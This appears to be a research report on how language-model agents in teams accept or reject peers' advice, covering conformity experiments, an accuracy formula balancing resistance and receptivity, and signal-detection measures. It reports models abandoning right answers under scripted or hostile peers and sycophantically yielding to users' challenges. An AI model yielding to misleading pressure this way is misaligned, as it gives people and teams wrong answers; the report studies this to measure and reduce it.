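# Rejecting misleading advice and accepting correct advice in teams of language-model agents

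## Agents that advise one another and the two errors they risk

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue the text it is given, which lets it answer questions, write code and plan work. It acts as an agent when it works on a task and can read messages from other models before it answers or acts. Developers often give several agents the same problem, hoping that one will catch what another missed.

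Agents can correct one another only if they change their answers in response to a peer, meaning another agent whose answer or argument they see. But changing answers also lets a peer's mistake spread. An agent can therefore make two errors. It can give up a right answer because a peer proposes a wrong one, or keep a wrong answer after a peer proposes the right one. Remedies for the first error often make the second more common, which can lower the agent's accuracy.

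### How agents advise one another

In the simplest arrangement, an agent sees its peers' answers and then gives its own. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) in this way. Each model first answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that several peer models agreed on a different answer. The experimenters scripted these messages without running any peer models, and on multiple-choice questions they used a fixed rule to choose the wrong option attributed to the peers.

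When four scripted peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22.8% of the questions they had first answered correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The rate was 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers without offering options. Some of the abandoned multiple-choice answers were lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo separately examined answers that a model had already kept when one peer gave a wrong answer, which it was more likely to have known. Four peers still overturned 14.7% of those answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

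In a debate, agents can reply to each other. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, paired two models on trivia questions. The models took turns, each reading the conversation so far, until they agreed or had used up four turns. Each gave its first answer without seeing the other's, because the researchers had found that the second model otherwise generally adopted the first one's answer, even when it would have answered differently alone. Every agent in a debate both gives and receives advice, and a mistake in an early turn stays in the text that both agents keep reading.

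An agent may also recommend an answer or an action to another agent, which then decides whether to follow the advice. For instance, one agent might be repairing a company's software while another proposes the next command to run. A bad command can do damage before there is a final answer to check. The adviser may also have its own goals.

Computer agents advised one another before language models existed. *On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Nunes and Oliveira, 2002) describes four learning programs that controlled traffic lights in a simulation, each at its own crossing and each with a different learning method. At the start of every light cycle, each program compared its current score with the best score any other had announced. If its own score was below a set fraction of that best score (usually 0.8), it sent a description of its traffic to the top scorer. The top scorer replied with the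 share of green time it would give to the north and south lanes, and the asking program then trained on this reply as though it were the correct answer.

Advice usually brought the weaker programs close to the best one's level quickly. But some programs with high scores had, by luck, never met heavy traffic. Their advice about traffic jams was harmful, and the others followed it because of those scores. Nunes and Oliveira observed that bad advice or blind reliance could set learning back, sometimes beyond recovery, and they hoped that programs could learn which advisers to trust in which situations. They based this on 30 trials under varying conditions and called the results preliminary. Unlike most language-model agents, their programs retrained on the advice, whereas a language model ordinarily keeps its internal settings unchanged when it reads a peer's message. Language-model agents can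 still make the same mistake about expertise, because a good record on one kind of problem is weak grounds for following an adviser on another.

### Four cases, of which two matter

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues illustrate their method with a trivia question whose answer is Shirley Bassey. One model proposes Paul McCartney, and in one version of the conversation the other insists on Bassey. Varying which model is right at the start gives four cases.

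| Agent's first answer | Peer's advice | Result if the agent follows it | Result if the agent keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassey (right) | Bassey (right) | Right | Right |
| Bassey (right) | McCartney (wrong) | Wrong | Right |
| McCartney (wrong) | Bassey (right) | Right | Wrong |
| McCartney (wrong) | McCartney, or another wrong name | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first and last rows, the agent's choice doesn't affect whether it ends up right. An agent that starts with Bassey, the right answer, and is advised to answer McCartney makes an error if it switches. This change from a right answer to a wrong one is a harmful revision. If the agent starts with McCartney and is advised to answer Bassey, switching is a beneficial revision, and the possible error is to reject the advice.

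Rejecting correct advice is much harder to notice than accepting misleading advice, which visibly changes a right answer to a wrong one. An agent that rejects a correction keeps its wrong answer, so anyone who looks only at changed answers will miss the error. A test that never offers the agent correct advice will also miss it.

The two middle rows can look alike to the agent. It holds one name, a peer proposes another, and nothing marks either as correct. Hussain and Nielbo give an example of each from one model, gemma-3-27b-it. In the first, the model gave up a right answer when its peers unanimously backed a wrong one, and in the second it gave up a wrong answer when they unanimously backed the right one. Firmness, a general reluctance to change one's answer whoever is right, would have prevented the harm in the first exchange and the benefit in the second. To do well in both, an agent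 needs discernment, the ability to tell correct advice from misleading advice.

The table simplifies what happens in practice. An agent may respond to advice by switching to a third answer or declining to answer, which Hussain and Nielbo saw on 2–9% of questions when wrong peers pressured the agent. Advice on a longer task can be partly right, as when a proposed repair to a program fixes one fault and introduces another. Trivia and multiple-choice questions avoid these complications because the experimenter knows the one right answer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) cautions that agents facing real stakes, incomplete information and competing goals may conform more or less than tests with invented peers suggest.

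### Peers and users

Much of the research on models that give way too easily looks at how they give way to people, not to other models. Researchers usually call it sycophancy when a model gives way to its user, and conformity when it gives way to peers. The two behaviors look similar from the outside. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B 1,000 trivia questions and answered each reply with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%.

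That challenge contained no rival answer and no reason. A peer's message usually names an answer, so it carries at least some information that might be useful, and there is more reason to consider it. Agreement with users and agreement with peers may also have different origins. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that people who judged models' answers tended to favour sycophantic ones. Developers commonly train models on such judgments, so it is clear why a model would learn to agree with users. It is less clear why the same training would teach it to agree with a group of other models.

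The findings on model size also differ. The same survey cites work in which larger models agreed with users more, and other work in which larger models were more independent of their peers. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between size and conformity to peers in models that use between 2.4 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time. Accuracy did predict conformity on the two multiple-choice tests, where models that knew more of the answers gave up fewer of them. The larger models in the earlier peer study may have been more independent because they were better at its questions, but this is a guess. Either way, the effect of size on sycophancy is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do among peers.

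How a model responds to users and how it responds to peers are related, however. After Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on conversations between models, using a balanced mix of good and bad persuasion, its accuracy no longer dropped when it was asked "Are you sure?" Training on peer conversations had carried over to a challenge that a user might make. Evidence about users can therefore suggest what to look for among peers, but researchers still have to test it with peers.

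### What psychologists learned from people

Most experiments with scripted peers derive from one that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in 1951. In *Effects of Group Pressure upon the Modification and Distortion of Judgments*, Asch (1952) wrote that he wanted to find the conditions under which people resist or yield to a group that seems to them to contradict the facts. A student sat among others who appeared to be fellow volunteers but were working for the experimenter. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length, and on certain rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer.

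*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports fuller figures from a later series with 123 students. People matching the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Against a unanimous wrong majority, the students went along with 36.8% of its wrong judgments, though about a quarter of the students never went along. Accounts of the experiment tend to leave out how often participants resisted. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a survey of textbooks in which none mentioned that 95% of participants had defied the group at least once.

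Some of Asch's variations have close counterparts in the work on models, but the results differ. A single opponent barely moved Asch's students, who erred 3.6% of the time, while three opponents raised this to 31.8%. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one wrong peer overturned 11.2% of right MMLU answers, about half the effect of four. A truthful partner cut the students' errors to a quarter, whereas one correct dissenter among the scripted peers lowered the models' rate only from 22.8% to 15.3%. Part of the difference must come from the tasks, since anyone can see which line is longer and many MMLU questions are hard, so it would be rash to conclude that a single peer sways models more easily than it sways people.

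Asch's students were almost always right to begin with, and the group pressured them by being wrong, so his design covers only the second row of the table. Without a group that is sometimes right, it cannot distinguish a student who weighed each judgment on its merits from one who would have defied any group. Hussain and Nielbo call the first attitude independence and the second anticonformity, terms they borrow from the 1960s psychologist Willis. The design's failure to separate the two matters more for agents.

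In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence that lead people to yield to a group. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say as evidence about reality, while normative influence leads him to meet others' expectations, sometimes by saying what he does not believe. Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Over 24 rounds with a wrong majority, these students averaged 5.92 errors in the group's direction, compared with 7.08 for students who answered face to face. Normative influence may have caused some of the remaining errors, because many of the students behind partitions had not realised that their answers were anonymous.

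Two of Deutsch and Gerard's other variations are relevant to teams. In one, they told some of the partitioned students that they belonged to a group, and that the groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students made 12.47 errors on average, more than twice as many as partitioned students who weren't told this, although each error hurt their group's chances. In the other, students in the face-to-face setting wrote down their own answer before hearing the others, and errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67. Writing an answer down first helped in these rounds, where the majority was always wrong. But Deutsch and Gerard explained the effect as pressure to stand by one's own judgment, which would presumably also make people keep a wrong answer when the others are right.

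How far the distinction applies to language models is uncertain, because they may have nothing like a wish for approval. Hussain and Nielbo found that wrong peers were slightly more persuasive on MMLU when they gave a one-line reason (24.9%, against 22.8% for a bare answer) and less persuasive when they claimed to be certain (18.6%). They take this to suggest that models treat reasons as evidence and give less weight to answers stated with certainty. The effect of claiming certainty is consistent, appearing in at least 21 of the 23 models on every test. The effect of giving a reason is small, and on GPQA it is only a tenth of a point. Most of the peers' influence comes from the fact that they agree with one another.

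*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives reasons, in the human case, to doubt that a firm agent is the safe choice. Other people are wrong no more often than we are, and they know things that we do not, so people gain enormously from communication, though it also exposes them to error and deceit. Sperber and colleagues argue that people manage this risk with a set of mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them. They contrast this vigilance with blind trust, not with trust itself, and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people move easily among strangers because everyone is watching everyone else a little. Hussain and Nielbo apply this reasoning to agents, arguing that one that becomes uniformly closed to others shuts out whatever was worth learning along with the misinformation.

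Vigilance requires evidence about the informant or the claim. According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent on the topic and intend to share what she knows. A listener can also check whether a claim fits with what he already believes. An agent that reads only that four peers chose option B has no evidence about their competence or intentions. It can compare B with its own knowledge, but that knowledge is likely to be limited on the questions it first got wrong.

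## How refusing more advice can lower accuracy

An agent with little evidence about its peers can still protect its right answers by rejecting more of their advice. Some of the rejected advice will be correct, so the agent's accuracy may rise or fall. The outcome depends largely on two rates, resistance and receptivity. Resistance is how often the agent keeps a right first answer after misleading advice. Receptivity is how often it replaces a wrong first answer with the right one after correct advice.

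### The accuracy formula

Suppose an agent answers a set of problems alone, then reads one peer's advice on each and answers again. Five quantities determine its final accuracy:

- *a*, its solo accuracy, the share of problems it gets right before any advice
- *w*, the chance that the peer's advice is misleading when the agent is right
- *c*, the chance that the peer's advice is correct when the agent is wrong
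- *R*, its resistance
- *P*, its receptivity

Final accuracy = *a*[1 − *w*(1 − *R*)] + (1 − *a*)*cP*

The first term is the share of problems on which the agent keeps a right answer, and the second is the share on which the peer corrects a wrong one.

The accuracy figures below are this report's own calculations from the formula, not experimental results. Earlier papers used similar accounting. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that when a model reviews its own answers, its final accuracy is a weighted sum of how often it keeps right answers and how often it fixes wrong ones. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applied the same accounting to any added model call, including one that supplies another model's advice. The rates in both papers combine how often the advice is wrong with how readily the agent follows it. The formula here separates the two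 because making an agent less gullible changes only how readily it follows advice.

A remedy therefore changes accuracy by

*aw* × (change in *R*) + (1 − *a*)*c* × (change in *P*)

Here *aw* is the share of all problems on which the agent is right and the peer is wrong, and (1 − *a*)*c* is the share on which the agent is wrong and the peer is right.

### Equally accurate peers

When agent and peer are equally accurate, these two shares are equal. The peer is right on *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of the problems, and setting this equal to *a* gives *aw* = (1 − *a*)*c*. The problems they both get right count toward both totals, so the agent and the peer must each get the same number right alone. This holds even if their errors are correlated, because two agents that make many of the same mistakes disagree less often, which shrinks both shares by the same amount.

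If both shares equal *d*, final accuracy is *a* + *d*(*R* + *P* − 1). Listening to the peer is then more accurate than working alone only if *R* + *P* exceeds 1, and a remedy helps only if it increases resistance by more than it reduces receptivity.

The threshold is 1 because an agent can reach *R* + *P* = 1 while ignoring the content of the advice. An agent that refuses all advice has *R* = 1 and *P* = 0. If it always follows advice, it has *R* = 0 and *P* = 1, and its accuracy becomes the peer's, which is the same as its own. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. To do better, an agent must give up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. It doesn't need to judge the advice to do this, because being surer of what it actually knows would be enough.

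Hussain and Nielbo tested models with four unanimous scripted peers, and their figures give an average *R* + *P* of 1.35 on MMLU, 1.11 on GPQA and 1.12 on SimpleQA, all above the threshold of 1. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small open-weight models with six unanimous scripted peers averaged 0.89. Only Qwen2.5-7B, which followed its peers almost every time, exceeded 1, reaching 1.03. Gemma-2-9B almost never accepted a correction and reached 0.87.

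The other two, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each had a sum of 0.79. They also changed about 44% of their answers when all six peers said only that they were unsure. An agent that changes answers this easily abandons correct answers and doesn't reliably adopt its peers' correct ones, so instability may explain the low sums as much as gullibility does. At these rates, either model would be more accurate keeping its first answer than taking advice from an equally accurate peer.

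### What one remedy does to accuracy

Hussain and Nielbo measured one remedy, called Reflection, that instructs the agent to reconsider the question on its own merits. On MMLU it raised resistance by 7.9 points, from 74.9% to 82.8%, and lowered receptivity by 15.3 points, from 59.6% to 44.3%. An agent with a solo accuracy of 75%, roughly these models' average on the test, would first get 1,200 of 1,600 problems right. If its peer is also right 75% of the time and errs independently, the peer would offer a wrong answer on 300 of those 1,200 problems and the right answer on 300 of the 400 that the agent got wrong.

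| Outcome over 1,600 problems | No added instruction | Reflection | Ignoring all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost | 75 | 52 | 0 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 179 | 133 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 81.5% | 80.1% | 75.0% |

With reflection, the agent keeps about 24 correct answers it would otherwise have abandoned but misses about 46 corrections it would otherwise have accepted, so accuracy falls by 1.4 points. Its peer's advice still improves its accuracy, but by less than it would without reflection.

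When an agent and its peer differ in ability, whether reflection raises accuracy depends on how often each is right when they disagree. Reflection lowers receptivity to correct advice by about 1.9 points for each point it adds to resistance to misleading advice. It therefore raises accuracy only if the agent is right in more than 66% of the disagreements in which one of the two is right. On GPQA, resistance rises by 8.3 points and receptivity falls by 16.0, which gives the same 66% threshold.

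A designer is more likely to know how often a peer's advice is right overall. Suppose it is right with the same probability *q* whether or not the agent is. Reflection then breaks even on MMLU when

0.75 × (1 − *q*) × 7.9 = 0.25 × *q* × 15.3

which gives a *q* of about 61%. Reflection raises accuracy only when advice is right less often than that. On GPQA, where the models' solo accuracy averaged 36.9%, the limit is about 23%, because the agent has far more wrong answers for a peer to correct. GPQA questions have four options, so a peer that picked at random would be right 25% of the time. Even that peer's advice is too good for Reflection to pay.

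SimpleQA is an exception because reflection raised resistance there by 10.0 points and lowered receptivity by only 8.0, so it would help an agent whose peer is equally accurate. But accuracy would rise by only about 0.2 of a point, because the models answered just 9.4% of the questions correctly and so had few right answers to protect. The margins of error on the two changes are wide enough that the true effect could be a small loss.

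Yang and colleagues tested a similar instruction without peers, urging Llama3-8B to be confident while it reviewed its own answers. On average over three tests, the model kept 5.3 percentage points more of its right answers and corrected 14.7 points fewer of its wrong ones than when they just asked the question again. Given its solo accuracy on each test, these changes lower its overall accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 points. A prompt to look for mistakes made it keep fewer right answers and correct more wrong ones, which lowered accuracy more, by 6 to 9 points.

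*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) recorded 6,925 live debates, each among three copies of one model, which are equally accurate by construction. It calculated that accuracy would have been 8 points lower if every panel had kept its initial majority answer. Refusing all revision would have prevented 251 changes from a right majority to a wrong one, but also 804 changes from a wrong majority to a right one. These counts describe the majority's answer, so they don't give *R* and *P* for a single agent.

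Training that produces accurate models can also make them less resistant to their peers' influence. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, tested models in simulated quiz contests with peers of varying reliability. The training method with the best overall performance made models less robust to social influence than they were before training.

### How far the assumptions hold

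The calculation assumes that resistance and receptivity are the same for every problem, but both vary. Scripted peers give a wrong answer on every question the agent got right, including easy ones that a real peer would seldom miss. Hussain and Nielbo found that models yielded much less in subjects where they were more accurate (a correlation of −0.92 across MMLU's 57 subjects). Real peers mostly err on hard problems, so resistance to their mistakes is probably lower than the scripted test suggests. Receptivity could be lower too, because the errors a peer can correct tend to be on easier problems, where agents may be more confident in their answers. How much Reflection changes either rate on those problems is unknown.

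Reitich tested how much a change in the mix of problems matters. He measured how often one model's worked solutions corrected or spoiled another's answers to arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, then used those rates to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 points. When they all came from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points, which fell to 3.8 when he used separate rates for each level. Some of this error reflects changes in the adviser's accuracy between levels, so it overstates how much *R* and *P* vary. Even so, 7.1 points is five times the loss calculated for Reflection, and a designer should measure the rates on the problems the team will face.

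The worked example also combines one peer's error rate with responses to four peers who agree. A single wrong peer overturned half as many right MMLU answers as four did, so a remedy would have fewer of these errors to prevent. Hussain and Nielbo did not measure receptivity to a single correct peer, so the true loss could be larger or smaller than 1.4 points.

Real groups also differ from scripted ones in that agreement among real peers is evidence that their answer is right. Four independent peers who are each right 75% of the time will all be right on 32% of problems and all be wrong on only 0.4%. When all four agree, they are right about 99% of the time, and Reflection would lower the agent's accuracy on those problems by 3.7 points. Copies of one model share many mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the model.

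So far, "working alone" has meant keeping the first answer, but an agent can also reconsider its answer without advice. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked models to revise their answers without any new information. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on a set of arithmetic word problems, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 80.8% to 72.3% on yes-or-no reading questions. Some of the apparent benefit or harm of advice may therefore come from answering a second time.

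*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) makes the fairer comparison between teams of ten identical small models that debated and teams whose members each revised alone. Debate never gave higher accuracy than revising alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. An agent can have *R* + *P* above 1 and still gain more from a second attempt on its own than from debate.

Finally, the formula gives equal weight to losing a right answer and missing a correction. With an equally accurate peer on MMLU, Reflection would break even if losing a right answer were weighted 1.9 times as heavily as missing a correction.

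### When firmness raises accuracy

Rejecting advice helps when the agent is much more reliable than its advisers. Reitich gave two models the same 500 arithmetic problems. Working alone, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of them and Mistral solved 34.6%. When Llama solved them again after reading Mistral's worked solutions, it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong, and its accuracy fell 16.4 points to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers and changed only 10 from right to wrong, and its accuracy rose by more than 50 points to 85.2%. Instructing both models to stand firm would therefore have helped Llama but badly hurt Mistral.

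High solo accuracy also leaves more right answers at risk and fewer wrong ones to fix. Reitich calculates that, to break even, the rate of correcting wrong answers must be 3 times the rate of spoiling right ones at 75% solo accuracy and 19 times at 95%. In Yang and colleagues' results on arithmetic word problems, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones after reviewing its own work, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. An equally accurate peer offsets this effect because it gives bad advice less often as both models improve.

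An agent can benefit from an adviser that is less accurate than itself. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), on agents that clean data, proposes that debate helps when the critic is more accurate than the agent it reviews, and hurts otherwise. That rule fits an agent that follows all advice, and the agents in the study accepted 95.3% of the critic's feedback before the researchers intervened. An agent that can sometimes tell correct advice from misleading advice doesn't need such an accurate adviser. At the MMLU rates without Reflection, an agent with 75% solo accuracy gains from any adviser that is right more than 56% of the time.

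A remedy like Reflection is therefore the best option only within a narrow range of advice accuracy, if at all. On MMLU, an agent made firmer by Reflection beats the ordinary agent when advice is right less than 61% of the time, but it beats an agent working alone only when advice is right more than 54% of the time. Below 54%, the designer would do better to withhold the advice. On GPQA there is no such range, because whenever advice is bad enough for Reflection to help, ignoring the advice works even better.

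Peers of similar ability can also do slightly more harm than good. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after reflecting alone and after seeing only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the full reasoning. Of these changes, 146 corrected a wrong answer, 166 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another. Blocking all 487 changes would have produced a net gain of only 20 right answers.

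Firmness is most useful against hostile peers. A peer that always argues for a wrong answer has *w* = 1 and *c* = 0, so any gain in resistance raises accuracy and lost receptivity doesn't lower it. But the designer usually doesn't know which peers are hostile. If honest peers are right 75% of the time, Reflection raises accuracy on MMLU once hostile peers supply more than 19% of the advice, and above 28% it is better to ignore all advice.

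Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested the effect of honest and hostile newcomers in live debates on hard mathematics problems. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B finished with 42% accuracy. Replacing one copy with an honest agent from another model family raised the honest agents' accuracy to 71%. When the newcomer was instead instructed to argue for a wrong answer, the accuracy of the two remaining copies fell to 22%. Based on these figures, the replacement raises expected accuracy as long as the chance that the newcomer is hostile is below 59%. Nilayam and colleagues also give a formula for this break-even chance, based on the share of answer changes that are harmful, which gives 98% here. The two thresholds differ because nearly 90% of answer changes were already harmful without an attacker, so that share could hardly rise even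 as accuracy fell by 20 points.

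## Measuring rejection of bad advice and acceptance of good advice

Differences of a few points in resistance and receptivity determine whether a remedy such as Reflection is worth using, so it matters how researchers measure them. Many tests offer only misleading advice, so they measure only resistance. A two-sided test also offers correct advice and measures both rates.

### The two-sided test

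Hussain and Nielbo use four steps:

1. The agent answers every question alone.
2. The experimenters separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. Peers propose a wrong answer to each question the agent got right, and the right answer to each question it got wrong.
4. The agent answers again. The questions it first got right give its resistance, and those it first got wrong give its receptivity.

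The question and the rest of the prompt stay the same, and the models run at a setting that removes most random variation from their answers. A changed answer should therefore be a response to the peers.

Qu and colleagues define the matching errors and corrections as conditional probabilities. If *t* is the right answer, *a*₀ the agent's first answer and *a*₁ its final one, then

harmful revision rate = Pr(*a*₁ ≠ *t* | *a*₀ = *t*)

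beneficial revision rate = Pr(*a*₁ = *t* | *a*₀ ≠ *t*)

where the vertical bar means "given that". When all the advice is misleading, the harmful revision rate is 1 − *R*. When all of it is correct, the beneficial revision rate is *P*. Rates from a live debate, where the advice is mixed, can't stand in for either. Papers also use other names for these quantities. *One Bias After Another* (2026), on the models that developers use to score answers during training, calls them "regressive" and "progressive" rates.

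Two tests with the same definitions can differ in what the agent sees. Hussain and Nielbo's second prompt contains the question and the peers' answers but not the agent's own first answer, whereas Qu and colleagues leave that answer in the conversation. Deutsch and Gerard's students yielded less to others' answers after writing down their own. If models behave similarly, showing an agent its first answer would raise resistance and lower receptivity, and the two papers' rates would not be directly comparable.

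### Why wrong peers alone are not enough

Like Asch's design, a test with only wrong peers cannot distinguish an agent that weighs each claim on its merits from one that rarely changes its answer. Correct advice separates them, because when both start with a wrong answer, the first is more likely to switch to the right one.

Hussain and Nielbo's names for these two attitudes, independence and anticonformity, come from a 1965 paper by Willis, but his earlier definitions were different. *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations* (Willis and Hollander, 1963) defined independence as giving the group's view no weight when deciding, and anticonformity as doing the opposite of what the group prescribes. By these definitions, an agent that refuses to change its answer is independent, but an agent with good discernment is neither independent nor anticonformist,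 because it follows its peers when they are right.

A test can distinguish contrarians from independent people only if the partner sometimes agrees with them. Willis and Hollander had 36 students judge whether lines were longer or shorter than a stated length. Each student saw a partner's scripted answers and could then change their own. The partner agreed with the student's first answer half the time. Contrarians and independent people both keep their first answer when the partner disagrees, but only contrarians switch when the partner agrees.

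In one group, the experimenters told the students that their partner had scored 3 out of 20 on a practice test, and marked the partner right only 10% of the time. These students changed their answers more readily when the partner agreed with them than when the partner disagreed. This can be sensible, because when there are two possible answers, a partner who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right. The students who went against the partner most tended to call the partner extremely helpful.

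In the standard two-sided test, peers always contradict the agent's first answer, so a contrarian agent keeps its answer and scores the same as a stubborn one. Adding questions on which peers endorse the agent's correct first answer would distinguish the two. Qu and colleagues ran this condition but left it out of their harmful revision rate. Contrarians may be rare. Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald (2013) note in *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* that people in one of Asch's experiments had 984 chances to move away from the majority's position and did so once. However, Asch's groups gave people no reason to think the majority was reliably wrong, and an agent told to distrust its peers might behave differently.

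### Threshold and sensitivity

Receptivity and resistance together show how an agent treats advice, but a remedy usually changes both. It is then hard to tell from the two percentages whether the agent has become better at distinguishing good advice from bad, or has only become more or less willing to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate these possibilities.

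The theory treats the agent as if it formed an impression of how good each piece of advice is. Correct advice makes a better impression on average, but some misleading advice makes a better impression than some correct advice. The agent accepts any advice whose impression exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the agent firmer, so it rejects more advice of both kinds. The agent's sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how discerning it is. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of correct and misleading advice, in units of the impressions' spread.

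*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models know when to use a software tool. The models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, when cases that called for the tool and cases that didn't were weighted equally. Their sensitivity was about the same, but their thresholds were far apart, with gemma-2-9b rarely using the tool even when it should have and Phi-3.5-mini using it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

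For advice, accepting a correct answer counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, then

*d*′ = z(*P*) − z(1 − *R*)

threshold = −½[z(*P*) + z(1 − *R*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A positive threshold means the agent leans toward rejecting advice. The invented agents below illustrate the measures.

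| Agent | Resistance | Receptivity | *d*′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Firmer | 90% | 41% | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| More discerning | 90% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |

For the firmer agent, z(0.41) is −0.23 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The difference is still 1.05, so its extra resistance comes entirely from a higher threshold. On a test with only wrong peers, it would score 90%, the same as the more discerning agent. Its *R* + *P* has also fallen, from 1.40 to 1.31, so it would lose accuracy with an equally accurate peer even though its discernment is unchanged.

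Hussain and Nielbo's average rates on their full question sets give a *d*′ of about 0.91 on MMLU, 0.30 on GPQA and 0.81 on SimpleQA. The sum *R* + *P* is nearly the same for GPQA and SimpleQA (1.11 and 1.15), but their *d*′ values differ widely because z magnifies differences near 0% and 100%, and SimpleQA receptivity is 95%. The sum is the better guide to accuracy with an equally accurate peer, while *d*′ is more useful for testing whether a remedy changed anything besides the threshold.

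Averages like these also tend to understate *d*′. If one agent has 90% resistance and 41% receptivity and another has the reverse, each has a *d*′ of 1.05, but averaging their rates gives 65.5% for both measures and a *d*′ of only 0.80. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, the share of initially correct MMLU answers that models abandoned for the wrong answer of four peers ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%, depending on the model. Because models can differ this much, researchers should calculate *d*′ for each one before averaging.

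A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes z infinite. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) use a standard correction, adding half a case to each count and one to each total. They applied signal detection to harmful requests, where a hit is refusing an unsafe request and a false alarm is refusing a safe one. All 13 models refused more readily when their standing instructions stressed refusal than when those instructions stressed answering. Of the variation that other factors left unexplained, the kind of instruction accounted for about 29% in the threshold but only 8% in *d*′. Refusing a request is a different task from rejecting advice, and the three most advanced models faced at most 30 requests each. Still, the result suggests that an instruction that raises resistance to advice may mostly move the threshold.

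### Right and wrong first answers come from different questions

In the two-sided test, whether a question comes with correct advice depends on the agent's own success on that question, whereas a standard signal detection experiment assigns signals to trials at random. Receptivity and resistance are therefore measured on different questions, and *d*′ is only an approximation.

Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first missed are probably harder. That could lower receptivity, because the model may be unable to see why the proposed answer is right. But a model may also hold its wrong answers less firmly. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models yielded to pressure consistently more often when their original answer was wrong, and suggested low confidence as the cause. Low confidence would raise both receptivity and *d*′, even in an agent that learned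 nothing from the advice. In Hussain and Nielbo's results, receptivity was highest on SimpleQA, where models knew least, so low confidence may be the stronger influence there.

One solution is to ask each question twice, once with each kind of advice. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 this way on 500 arithmetic problems, using a wrong hint and a valid one for each. With four existing self-correction methods, the model followed 7.8% to 11.4% of the wrong hints and accepted all the valid ones. With the paper's own method, it followed no wrong hints but accepted only 88% of the valid ones.

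After the half-case correction, *d*′ is about 4.3 for the new method and 4.3 to 4.5 for the others, so the new method's perfect record against wrong hints could come from a higher threshold for accepting any hint. These values are fragile, since *d*′ for the new method would be 3.7 if the true rate of following wrong hints were 0.6%, the top of the margin of error. The design is also limited because GPT-5.1 could presumably solve most of the problems alone, so most valid hints would have matched its own answer and accepting them would not have corrected an error.

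Another solution is to assign the first answer. In a balanced test by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the tested model replies to a conversation between other models. In half the conversations, a wrong answer follows a right one, and in the other half the order is reversed. This ensures equal numbers of both cases, but the tested model might never have given the first answer itself.

An experimenter could also have the agent answer each question several times, then offer misleading advice after its right answers and correct advice after its wrong ones. This would test both kinds of advice on the same question, using the agent's own answers. However, it would only work for questions the agent sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and the agent may be unusually easy to sway on those.

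### Guesses, other answers and small samples

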